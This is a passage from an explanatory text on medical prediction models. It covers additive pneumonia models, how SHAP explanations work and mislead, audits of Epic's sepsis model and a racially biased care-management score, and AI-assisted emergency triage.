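log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last input) + selected pairs

In this model, the computer works out the shape of each curve from the data, whereas in a logistic regression each curve has to be a straight line. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much they would help explain what the single curves miss, and adds the best ten. A pair such as age and cancer appears as a coloured map, because the effect of one depends on the other. The complete model has 56 terms, and a doctor can look at every one.

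The height of a curve is the amount it adds to the patient's log-odds. The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. The baseline is roughly −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log-odds of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30%. A 40-year-old with the same fever has log-odds of −1.47, or a risk of 19%.

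The model's asthma term was again below zero, so it lowered a patient's predicted risk. An expert can delete the term or raise it above zero. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model would be less safe, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Deleting the asthma term would treat asthma patients as average, but without hospital care their risk is much higher. Choosing a value above zero is harder because the data include nobody who stayed at home, so the expert has to estimate it.

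The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appearing to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with these conditions get earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the original project had recognised either pattern, although they had readable models of the same patients. A readable model makes it possible to notice a fault, but someone still has to look at the right curve and find it odd.

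The heart rate curve revealed a fault in the data. There were no values between 40 and 120, and 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, because the database used zero both for a normal pulse and for one that nobody had recorded. If a doctor asked why the model treated her patient's heart as healthy, the reason might be that nobody had recorded the patient's pulse.

### Sharing out one prediction

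An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for each output of an unreadable model, without changing the model. SHAP, a common method of this kind, adapts mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's score and a baseline score among the model's inputs, and each input's share is its SHAP value.

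With two inputs, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an invented model predicts the risk of death from breathing and blood pressure:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal breathing | 4% | 12% |
| Fast breathing | 10% | 30% |

A patient with both warning signs has a risk of 30%. Compared with someone who has neither, there are 26 percentage points to share out. The method adds the signs one at a time, in both possible orders:

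- Breathing first: fast breathing adds 6 points (from 4 to 10), then low blood pressure adds 20 (from 10 to 30).
- Blood pressure first: low blood pressure adds 8 points (from 4 to 12), then fast breathing adds 18 (from 12 to 30).

The SHAP value is the average over the two orders. Fast breathing gets (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points and low blood pressure gets (20 + 8) / 2 = 14, for a total of 26. With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion combinations to evaluate, so software uses samples or mathematical shortcuts.

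The shares depend on the baseline, which is the person the patient is compared with. In this table, the patient and the model stay the same and only the baseline changes.

| Compared with a patient who has | Baseline risk | Share of fast breathing | Share of low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 4% | 12 points | 14 points |
| Fast breathing only | 10% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Low blood pressure only | 12% | 18 points | 0 points |

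All three rows are correct. In practice, software usually averages over a group of patients, and a group from a lung ward would produce different reasons from a group from the whole hospital. If the screen shows only the shares, the doctor can't tell which comparison the developers chose.

She might also misread a share as how much the score would fall if the sign went away. In the first row, fast breathing has a share of 12 points, but if the patient's breathing returned to normal, the model's output would drop by 18 points, from 30% to 12%.

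Correlated inputs cause further trouble. Imagine another model that ignores breathing completely and predicts 20% for patients with low blood pressure and 4% for everyone else. In the comparison group, half the patients have both signs and half have neither, so the average prediction is 12% and a patient with both signs is 8 points above it. There are two common ways to calculate the shares:

- The software fills in a missing input at random from the whole group. Low blood pressure then gets all 8 points and fast breathing gets none, which matches what the model does. The drawback is that this method also feeds the model combinations that no patient has, such as fast breathing with normal blood pressure. A more complicated model may respond to them in arbitrary ways.
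- The software fills in a missing input only from patients who match on the known one. Everyone in the group with fast breathing also has low blood pressure, so knowing either sign is enough to raise the expected prediction to 20%. Each sign gets 4 points, and half the credit goes to an input that the model never uses.

Other after-the-fact methods have similar weaknesses. LIME, a popular method, generates artificial patients similar to the real one and fits a simple formula to the model's scores for them, so its explanation depends on how similar to the real patient they have to be. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the inputs that would alter the result. There are often many such changes, and some, such as being ten years younger, are not useful.

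If the Pittsburgh team had been able to run SHAP on the neural network, the explanations for asthma patients would probably have shown asthma lowering their predicted risk, which could have exposed the problem. For an additive model without pairs, the SHAP values measured against the average patient are the heights of the curves, provided the software uses the first of the two methods and works in log-odds. The two approaches can therefore give a doctor identical numbers for a single patient. The additive model's advantage is that an expert can inspect the whole curve before any patient arrives and change it without retraining the model.

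A doctor might see a SHAP value showing that asthma lowered her patient's predicted risk by five points. This may describe the calculation accurately, but she can't tell from it whether he has asthma or his record is wrong. She also can't tell whether asthma itself protects people or whether the intensive care given to asthma patients lowered their risk. Nor can she see that the model predicted death after hospital treatment, when she is thinking of sending him home.

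The readable curve has the same limits. People recognised the asthma pattern as a fault because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Few patterns are so obviously wrong. For example, the age curve has a small jump at 67, and Caruana and colleagues could only suggest reasons, such as changes in activity and health insurance after retirement.

### Rudin's rule and the price of a readable model

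Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks hospitals should stop trying to explain black boxes, which are models people can't read. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that such explanations are likely to prolong bad practice and could do great harm, and that developers should build readable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin wrote with colleagues, restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. The survey adds that black boxes would rarely if ever be used under this rule.

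Logic supports her view. If a readable summary matched the black box's output for every patient, the hospital could use the summary instead, while a summary that differs for some patients misdescribes the model in those cases. This objection applies only partly to SHAP because its shares always add up to the actual score, but very different models can produce the same shares.

The results from Caruana and colleagues don't support the common objection that readable models are generally less accurate. The second task in the table was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

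| Model | Readable | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on one task and was 0.0002 below the highest on the other. Logistic regression did worse partly because doctors had divided age and blood results into ranges for it. When the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUC on the pneumonia task fell by about 0.01. The comparison is limited because some of the researchers had developed the method they were testing, and the table includes no neural network. Both tasks also used inputs that make sense one at a time, whereas a separate curve for each pixel of an X-ray would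 mean nothing to a radiologist.

A stronger objection is that a model can be readable in principle but too long for anyone to read. The model that predicted returns to hospital had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays, in total and over the last year, the last six months and the last three months. These correlated counts overlap, so the model spreads the credit for one fact about the patient over four curves, which makes even a glass-box model harder to interpret.

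When a model has thousands of terms, experts need to know which ones to check first. Caruana and colleagues suggest several ways of sorting them, including by how much accuracy the model loses without each term. But if few patients were pregnant, a dangerous error about pregnant women would rank low on that list. It would be more likely to rank near the top if terms were sorted by the largest effect each can have on any single patient. In a 2017 talk, Caruana imagined a model with data on a million patients, thousands of inputs and an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. His own model for predicting returns to hospital shows that this would take a lot of work.

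Rudin's rule is also hard to apply as written, because nobody can easily prove that no good readable model exists. A hospital could more realistically require developers to build a serious readable alternative from the same data and publish the difference in accuracy. Doctors could then decide whether the gain in accuracy was worth giving up a model they could read.

### The suicide-risk project

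A recent Dutch project had the same disagreement but did not settle it this way. In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026) followed a mental health institution in Eindhoven as it built a model to predict suicide incidents within a month among hospital patients. The developers used the records of 5,044 patients and a method based on boosted trees. They put accuracy first for a good reason. Hummel and colleagues cite research showing that traditional statistical models predict suicide only slightly better than chance.

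The clinicians told the developers that they needed the model to be accurate and also to show why a patient's risk was high, so that they could trust it, plan treatment and account for their decisions. Hummel and colleagues heard these views mainly through the development team, so the clinicians' own account might differ. The developers accepted the criticism, and one of them took a course in explainable AI. They planned to work with the clinicians to design a display of reasons, and summed up the aim as "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". The institution has not yet used the model on patients.

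Hummel and colleagues describe a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, but they give no accuracy figure for a readable alternative in their account of how the team built the model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the clinicians would have lost a lot of accuracy or almost none by using one.

Problems in the data would also affect the planned display. The records contained no measure of how well patients and therapists got on, so the developers instead used the number of main practitioners a patient had during the stay. If the display listed a poor therapeutic relationship as a reason, this might only be because staff had changed shifts or left. The institution's own suicide questionnaire was promising, but only 22% of cases had a recent one, and clinicians suspected that staff mostly filled it in when they were already worried. As with asthma and intensive care, the record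 would partly reflect what staff did about a risk. The outcome to be predicted was also uncertain, because two registers at the institution gave different numbers of suicide incidents.

According to Hummel and colleagues, clinicians need to know which factors contributed most to a patient's risk, which of them can change, and which treatments are likely to help. SHAP can address only the first, and it shows only how much each factor contributed to the model's score. If it showed that frequent changes of practitioner had raised a patient's score, clinicians would still not know whether keeping the same practitioner would make the patient safer.

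## Two commercial scores audited by outside researchers

The Pittsburgh team built its own pneumonia models and could examine how they worked. A hospital that buys a model has to rely on what the company discloses and on what the hospital can learn from its own patients. Two groups of American researchers compared the scores of thousands of patients with what later happened to them. One group studied a score that warns of sepsis, the other a score that selects patients for extra care, and both found serious faults.

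### What Epic told its customers

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory reaction to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and prompt treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to find these patients early.

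The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic developed it on data from three health care organisations that it did not name. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Epic suggested a value between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

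*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, in Fierce Healthcare, quotes a statement in which Epic denied that the model was a secret. Epic said administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and customers could find accuracy figures and training details on its customer website. Epic's internal documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. So a hospital that bought the model could learn a good deal about it, though a doctor on the ward would have had to ask an administrator. The Michigan researchers objected to the growth of "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", which no outsider could check.

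### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the claims on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays in the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

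The published figures are enough to reconstruct what happened at Michigan's alert threshold:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while setting off alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. A low score was barely reassuring, because patients without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for patients in general.

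Many of the correct alerts were also unnecessary. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It called the threshold of six relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more than 67% of the cases. The AUC would remain 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

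The gap between the two sets of figures is better explained by what Epic trained the model to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or blood tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had measured different things. But hospitals buy a warning system mainly to find patients whose sepsis their doctors haven't recognised yet.

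### A score that follows the doctors

A model can look accurate with this kind of target just by copying doctors. An extreme, invented example is a score that stays at 2 for every patient until a doctor orders antibiotics, then jumps to 10. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 90% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If an auditor uses each patient's highest score during the stay, a patient with sepsis outscores one without it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.90. If the auditor uses only scores from before the order, every patient scores 2 and the AUC is 0.50.

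The first version of Epic's model included antibiotics among its inputs. Kamran and colleagues tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

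| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so in the last row an alert was about as useful as picking a patient at random.

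Some of this drop occurred because predicting earlier is harder. At the first sign of suspicion, a typical patient's record held 22 orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on doctors.

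The method may also have lowered the last figure, 0.47. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient who never needs treatment has days to reach a high score, while a patient treated after three hours has only those three hours. This affects both models, so the comparison between them is more informative than the 0.47 itself. That figure doesn't prove that Epic's model ranked patients backwards.

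Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A patient's score may therefore be low because nobody has suspected sepsis yet. If a doctor then gives the patient antibiotics, the score may rise because it reflects her own suspicion. A screen that listed the reasons for the low score might correctly include "no antibiotics", but that would not help her decide whether to give them.

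Epic told Becker's that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published findings that it benefited patients. Both findings could be true, since a hospital that introduces alerts may also organise its sepsis treatment better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals partly explains these differences. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are also the hospitals that most need a warning system.

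### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the regression with boosted trees and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. It also changed the target from billing codes to Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medicines and procedures among the inputs, so the new version still uses some information about what staff have done.

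*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, scores before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, scores before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
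| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical head start on clinicians, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second version did better than the first at every site and every threshold. The first, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers left out scores from after clinicians had acted. False alarms remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

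But the new version is harder to check at the bedside. A score of 20 would set off an alert at the Michigan threshold and at none of the others, so a doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume that a low score at one is low at another. She would also have to ask which version is running. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 organisations still using the first. In a patient's first hour, the second version is unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

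Any audit that identifies sepsis from records of care can misclassify patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if he had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If both the doctors and the model missed a patient's sepsis, and he got neither, he counts as a patient without sepsis and his low score counts as correct. An alert can also lead a doctor to order treatment that then counts as evidence of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge both problems and note that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests that the second effect was small.

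The target a sepsis model is trained to predict may still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning two hours before the patient met the definition might look early in an audit but come too late for these clinicians.

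### Patients who cost less than they needed

American health systems use the second commercial score to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They select patients because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools, using a large academic hospital's data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

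The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received extra information about each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers first compared Black and white patients with equal scores. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been equally ill. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients at the same score, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher.

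To estimate how much this affected selection, they simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is often quoted, but no working model could be expected to match it, because the researchers already knew the patients' actual illnesses when they made the swaps.

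Obermeyer and colleagues looked for the cause in what the company had trained the model to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The model predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have passed the model. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible barriers to care, such as transport, work, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

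The model, which did not use race as an input, ranked Black patients too low because it accurately predicted that the health system would spend less on them. The liver score's five-year target is a similar mismatch.

The researchers trained three new models using the same method and the same kinds of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

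| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the spending, though, and saving money was one purpose of the programme. Predicting cost was therefore defensible, and it was standard in the industry. But such programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, so avoidable cost is a better target even for a health system that only wants to save money.

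The doctors' judgement corrected very little of this bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records, but they don't bear all the responsibility because eligibility rules also affected who joined.

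After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated it on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then began working together, unpaid, on a better version of the score.

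### What the auditors could see

Neither audit required anyone to follow the calculation inside the model. To measure the faults, the researchers needed the scores, the date or time of each score, and records of what happened to many patients. Kamran and colleagues also needed the exact times of doctors' orders. Michigan could supply all of this for Epic's model because it was a customer with its own data scientists. A small hospital might have the same records but no one to analyse them.

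Explaining the faults required more information than finding them, and in both audits a brief description of the model's prediction target was more useful for this than the model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues knew which inputs the company used and what it had trained the model to predict. Without knowing the target, they could still have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they would have had to guess why. Singh's explanation of the sepsis results likewise depended on knowing how Epic had defined a case and its starting time.

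A company that has paid to develop a model may treat it as a trade secret because it doesn't want competitors to copy it for nothing. It may also fear that a hospital that knew which entries raise a score could record more diagnoses to get more patients into a funded programme. And it may worry that people will quote an accuracy figure from one hospital as if it applied everywhere.

These reasons support protecting a formula, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the target, the list of inputs or the test results. A competitor would have gained little from learning that the care-management score predicted cost, because rival products did the same. Hospitals that wanted to game Epic's first model could already read the formula, according to the company. The worry about misleading figures is a good argument for publishing results from more hospitals. Whether American rules require software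 makers to disclose any of this is a separate question from whether disclosure would harm them.

Disclosure to customers isn't enough either. Hundreds of hospitals had access to Epic's documents, yet the Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent test, three years after the model's release. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite Epic's accuracy figures for the second version, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, which came from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. An editorial published with the 2021 study, which Fierce Healthcare quotes, argued that health systems should pay for data scientists who can test such models locally. It also warned that more complex models might be too hard to test locally, in which case developers would have to publish their results and inputs or supply code and data on request. The 2026 study suggests that this warning was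 too pessimistic about testing, since four health systems managed to test a model made of boosted trees, though that doesn't mean clinicians could read such a model.

### From a group to one patient

Suppose a Black woman with four chronic conditions ranks at the 90th percentile, too low for automatic selection. Her doctor has read the audit and suspects that the cost target lowered her rank. The audit makes this more likely but can't confirm it, because the 4.8 and 3.8 conditions are averages, and some Black patients rank low because their illnesses are mild and under control.

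Someone could test the suspicion by running the woman's data through one model that predicts cost and another that predicts illness, then comparing her two ranks. The test would require her inputs for that year, both models and the scores of all the other patients. If she ranked much higher by illness, the doctor would know that the choice of target mattered in her case. The doctor still wouldn't know why the woman's costs had been so low. Perhaps she had needed little care or had been unable to get an appointment. In the invented ward, a fresh blood sample could show B's true lactate, but no test can show what this woman would have cost if she had found it easier to see a specialist. The researchers could estimate that for Black patients as a group only because they could compare them with thousands of white patients in similar health.

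The sepsis audits leave the same gap. If a family asked why the model missed their father, one of the 1,709, the answer might be that he scored five when the threshold was six, that his blood results were old, or that no doctor had yet suspected an infection. The investigator couldn't tell which from the count of missed cases and would have to check the father's scores and the data behind them.

Explanations of single cases would not have uncovered the racial bias either. An accurate explanation of the woman's score would list low spending and few specialist visits. Her doctor might find that reasonable, and so might the doctors of all the other patients who ranked too low for the same reason. Race would not appear in any of the explanations, because the model never used it.

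## Triage models and language models in emergency departments

A triage nurse ranks patients within minutes of their arrival at an emergency department. The nurse asks what is wrong, measures vital signs and decides who sees a doctor now and who can wait, before any blood results or scans are available. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that relies largely on the nurse's judgement. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of hospital uses, the assigned levels vary a lot from one clinician to another.

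*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) gives the outcomes of 183,789 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments in 2024. Its counts show how much can be inferred about a patient from each triage level.

| Level | Meaning | Visits | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately | 1,721 | 88% |
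| 2 | High risk, confused, or in severe pain or distress | 33,112 | 58% |
| 3 | Stable, probably needs two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan | 119,597 | 31% |
| 4 | Stable, probably needs one resource | 28,750 | 5% |
| 5 | Stable, probably needs none | 514 | 3% |

Level 3 contained 65% of the patients. The hospitals admitted 31% of those patients, compared with 32% of all patients, so for most patients the level was almost no help in predicting admission.

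The worst mistake is to rank a very sick patient too low. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* describes this problem in China, which uses a four-level scale. Some critically ill patients there are placed in the bottom two levels and wait in line, sometimes for hours, before anyone notices how sick they are. Ranking too many patients high also does harm, because they take up staff and beds that sicker people need.

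In many American departments, patients at levels 4 and 5 go to a fast-track area, where staff treat minor problems quickly and often without a bed. A patient whom the nurse wrongly puts at level 4 may therefore see a clinician sooner than he would have at level 3, but the fast-track staff will be expecting minor problems.

### How TriageGO chooses a level

TriageGO is software that recommends one of the five levels to the nurse. Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a subsidiary of the medical technology company Danaher, sells it. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and way of arriving, for example by ambulance. From these it predicts three outcomes:

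- critical care, which means death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department
- admission to hospital

If a patient's predicted risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission.

Under this rule, a small change in risk can move a patient two levels. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a 2% risk of critical care is enough for level 2, and that patients below it need a 20% chance of admission for level 3. A man with a 1.9% risk of critical care and a 15% chance of admission gets level 4. If a slightly faster pulse raised his critical care risk to 2.1%, he would get level 2. The nurse would want to know how close he was to the threshold, but a list of the factors behind his score doesn't include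 that.

TriageGO's recommended level also means something different from the nurse's. When choosing between levels 3 and 4, the nurse estimates how many tests and treatments the patient will need, while TriageGO's recommendation is based on the patient's chance of admission. A man with a deep cut and a possible fracture may need stitches and an X-ray but almost certainly won't stay overnight. The nurse could correctly put him at level 3 while TriageGO recommends level 4, even if both estimates are accurate.

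A more dangerous gap involves patients who need immediate treatment and then recover. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes but often goes home the same day, without surgery or intensive care. In the training data, this patient would have none of the three outcomes. Successful treatment could therefore make a dangerous condition look safe, as it did with asthma in the pneumonia model.

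TriageGO shows the nurse a recommended level within seconds, along with reasons in ordinary sentences, which it generates from the patient's SHAP values. The nurse can then assign whatever level she thinks is right, which makes TriageGO much easier to overrule than the UK liver score. Stale inputs are also less of a problem because someone has just measured the vital signs, although the list of medical problems may be old.

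Some evidence suggests that the approach works. The review *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey* summarises a 2018 study of an earlier version, based on 172,726 visits. Patients whom the model moved up from level 3 to level 1 or 2 were almost five times as likely to have a critical outcome and twice as likely to need admission.

### More patients at the lower levels

Taylor and colleagues studied TriageGO in use and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with 180 days afterwards, covering 174,648 visits in total. Levin and colleagues, who reused the data for an economic analysis, give these figures:

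| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software. As with the UK liver scheme, the pandemic or other changes may account for part of the difference. The three sites started on different dates, which reduces this problem a little because a single outside event is less likely to have coincided with the change at all of them.

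The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, while the number at levels 4 and 5 rose by more than 12,000. The main change was that nurses ranked more patients as low priority. That is good for patients with minor problems, who leave sooner. Whether it was safe depends on how many patients at levels 4 and 5 turned out to be seriously ill, which can't be judged from the time saved. The totals also don't show how often nurses overruled the software, or whether they were right to do so.

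Hospitals have a financial reason to like the result, because revenue rose by $15.4 million as the departments treated more patients. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals kept $12.6 million of this if most of their costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as an average one.

Danaher funded the economic analysis. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who also worked on the original study, work for Danaher and are entitled to royalties from the technology. Taylor reports research funding from another Danaher subsidiary. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but the Michigan researchers' independent test of Epic's sepsis score shows why someone without a stake in TriageGO should test it too.

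### When the main reason is the nurse's own level

Brown and colleagues used the Mayo Clinic data to build models that predict at triage whether a patient will need admission. They trained six models on 620,729 visits from 2020 to 2023 and tested them on the visits from 2024. The best, a boosted-tree model, had an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.802 for logistic regression. It flagged 79% of the patients who were later admitted, and 63% of the patients it flagged were admitted.

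The gap between the two models probably exaggerates what a hospital would lose by using a readable one. For the regression, Brown and colleagues replaced each category, such as the type of complaint, with a whole number. A regression treats these numbers as quantities, so complaint 20 gets twenty times the effect of complaint 1, even though the numbering is arbitrary. They gave the boosted trees the categories in a suitable form. They also did little to tune the regression and didn't try an additive model like the one that did so well on pneumonia.

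The researchers calculated SHAP values for individual patients and suggested showing them to clinicians as a "heads-up display". They haven't tested the display with any staff.

The model's most influential input was the triage level the nurse had just assigned. If she puts a patient at level 3 when he should be at level 2, the model lowers his predicted chance of admission, and the display lists "level 3" as a reason. If she then takes the low score as a second opinion confirming her decision, she has partly counted her own opinion twice. Two other important inputs, the type of complaint and the way the patient arrived, come from the same triage process. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the nurse's judgement contributes to the model's accuracy.

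To get a real second opinion, the nurse would need a score calculated without her triage level. The same explanation could be useful to a manager looking for beds upstairs, because he hasn't met the patient and doesn't already know the nurse's level. Brown and colleagues think planning beds may be the easiest use for such a model. It is also closer than triage to what the model predicts. For example, an old man with a broken hip will certainly need a bed but may be able to wait an hour for a doctor.

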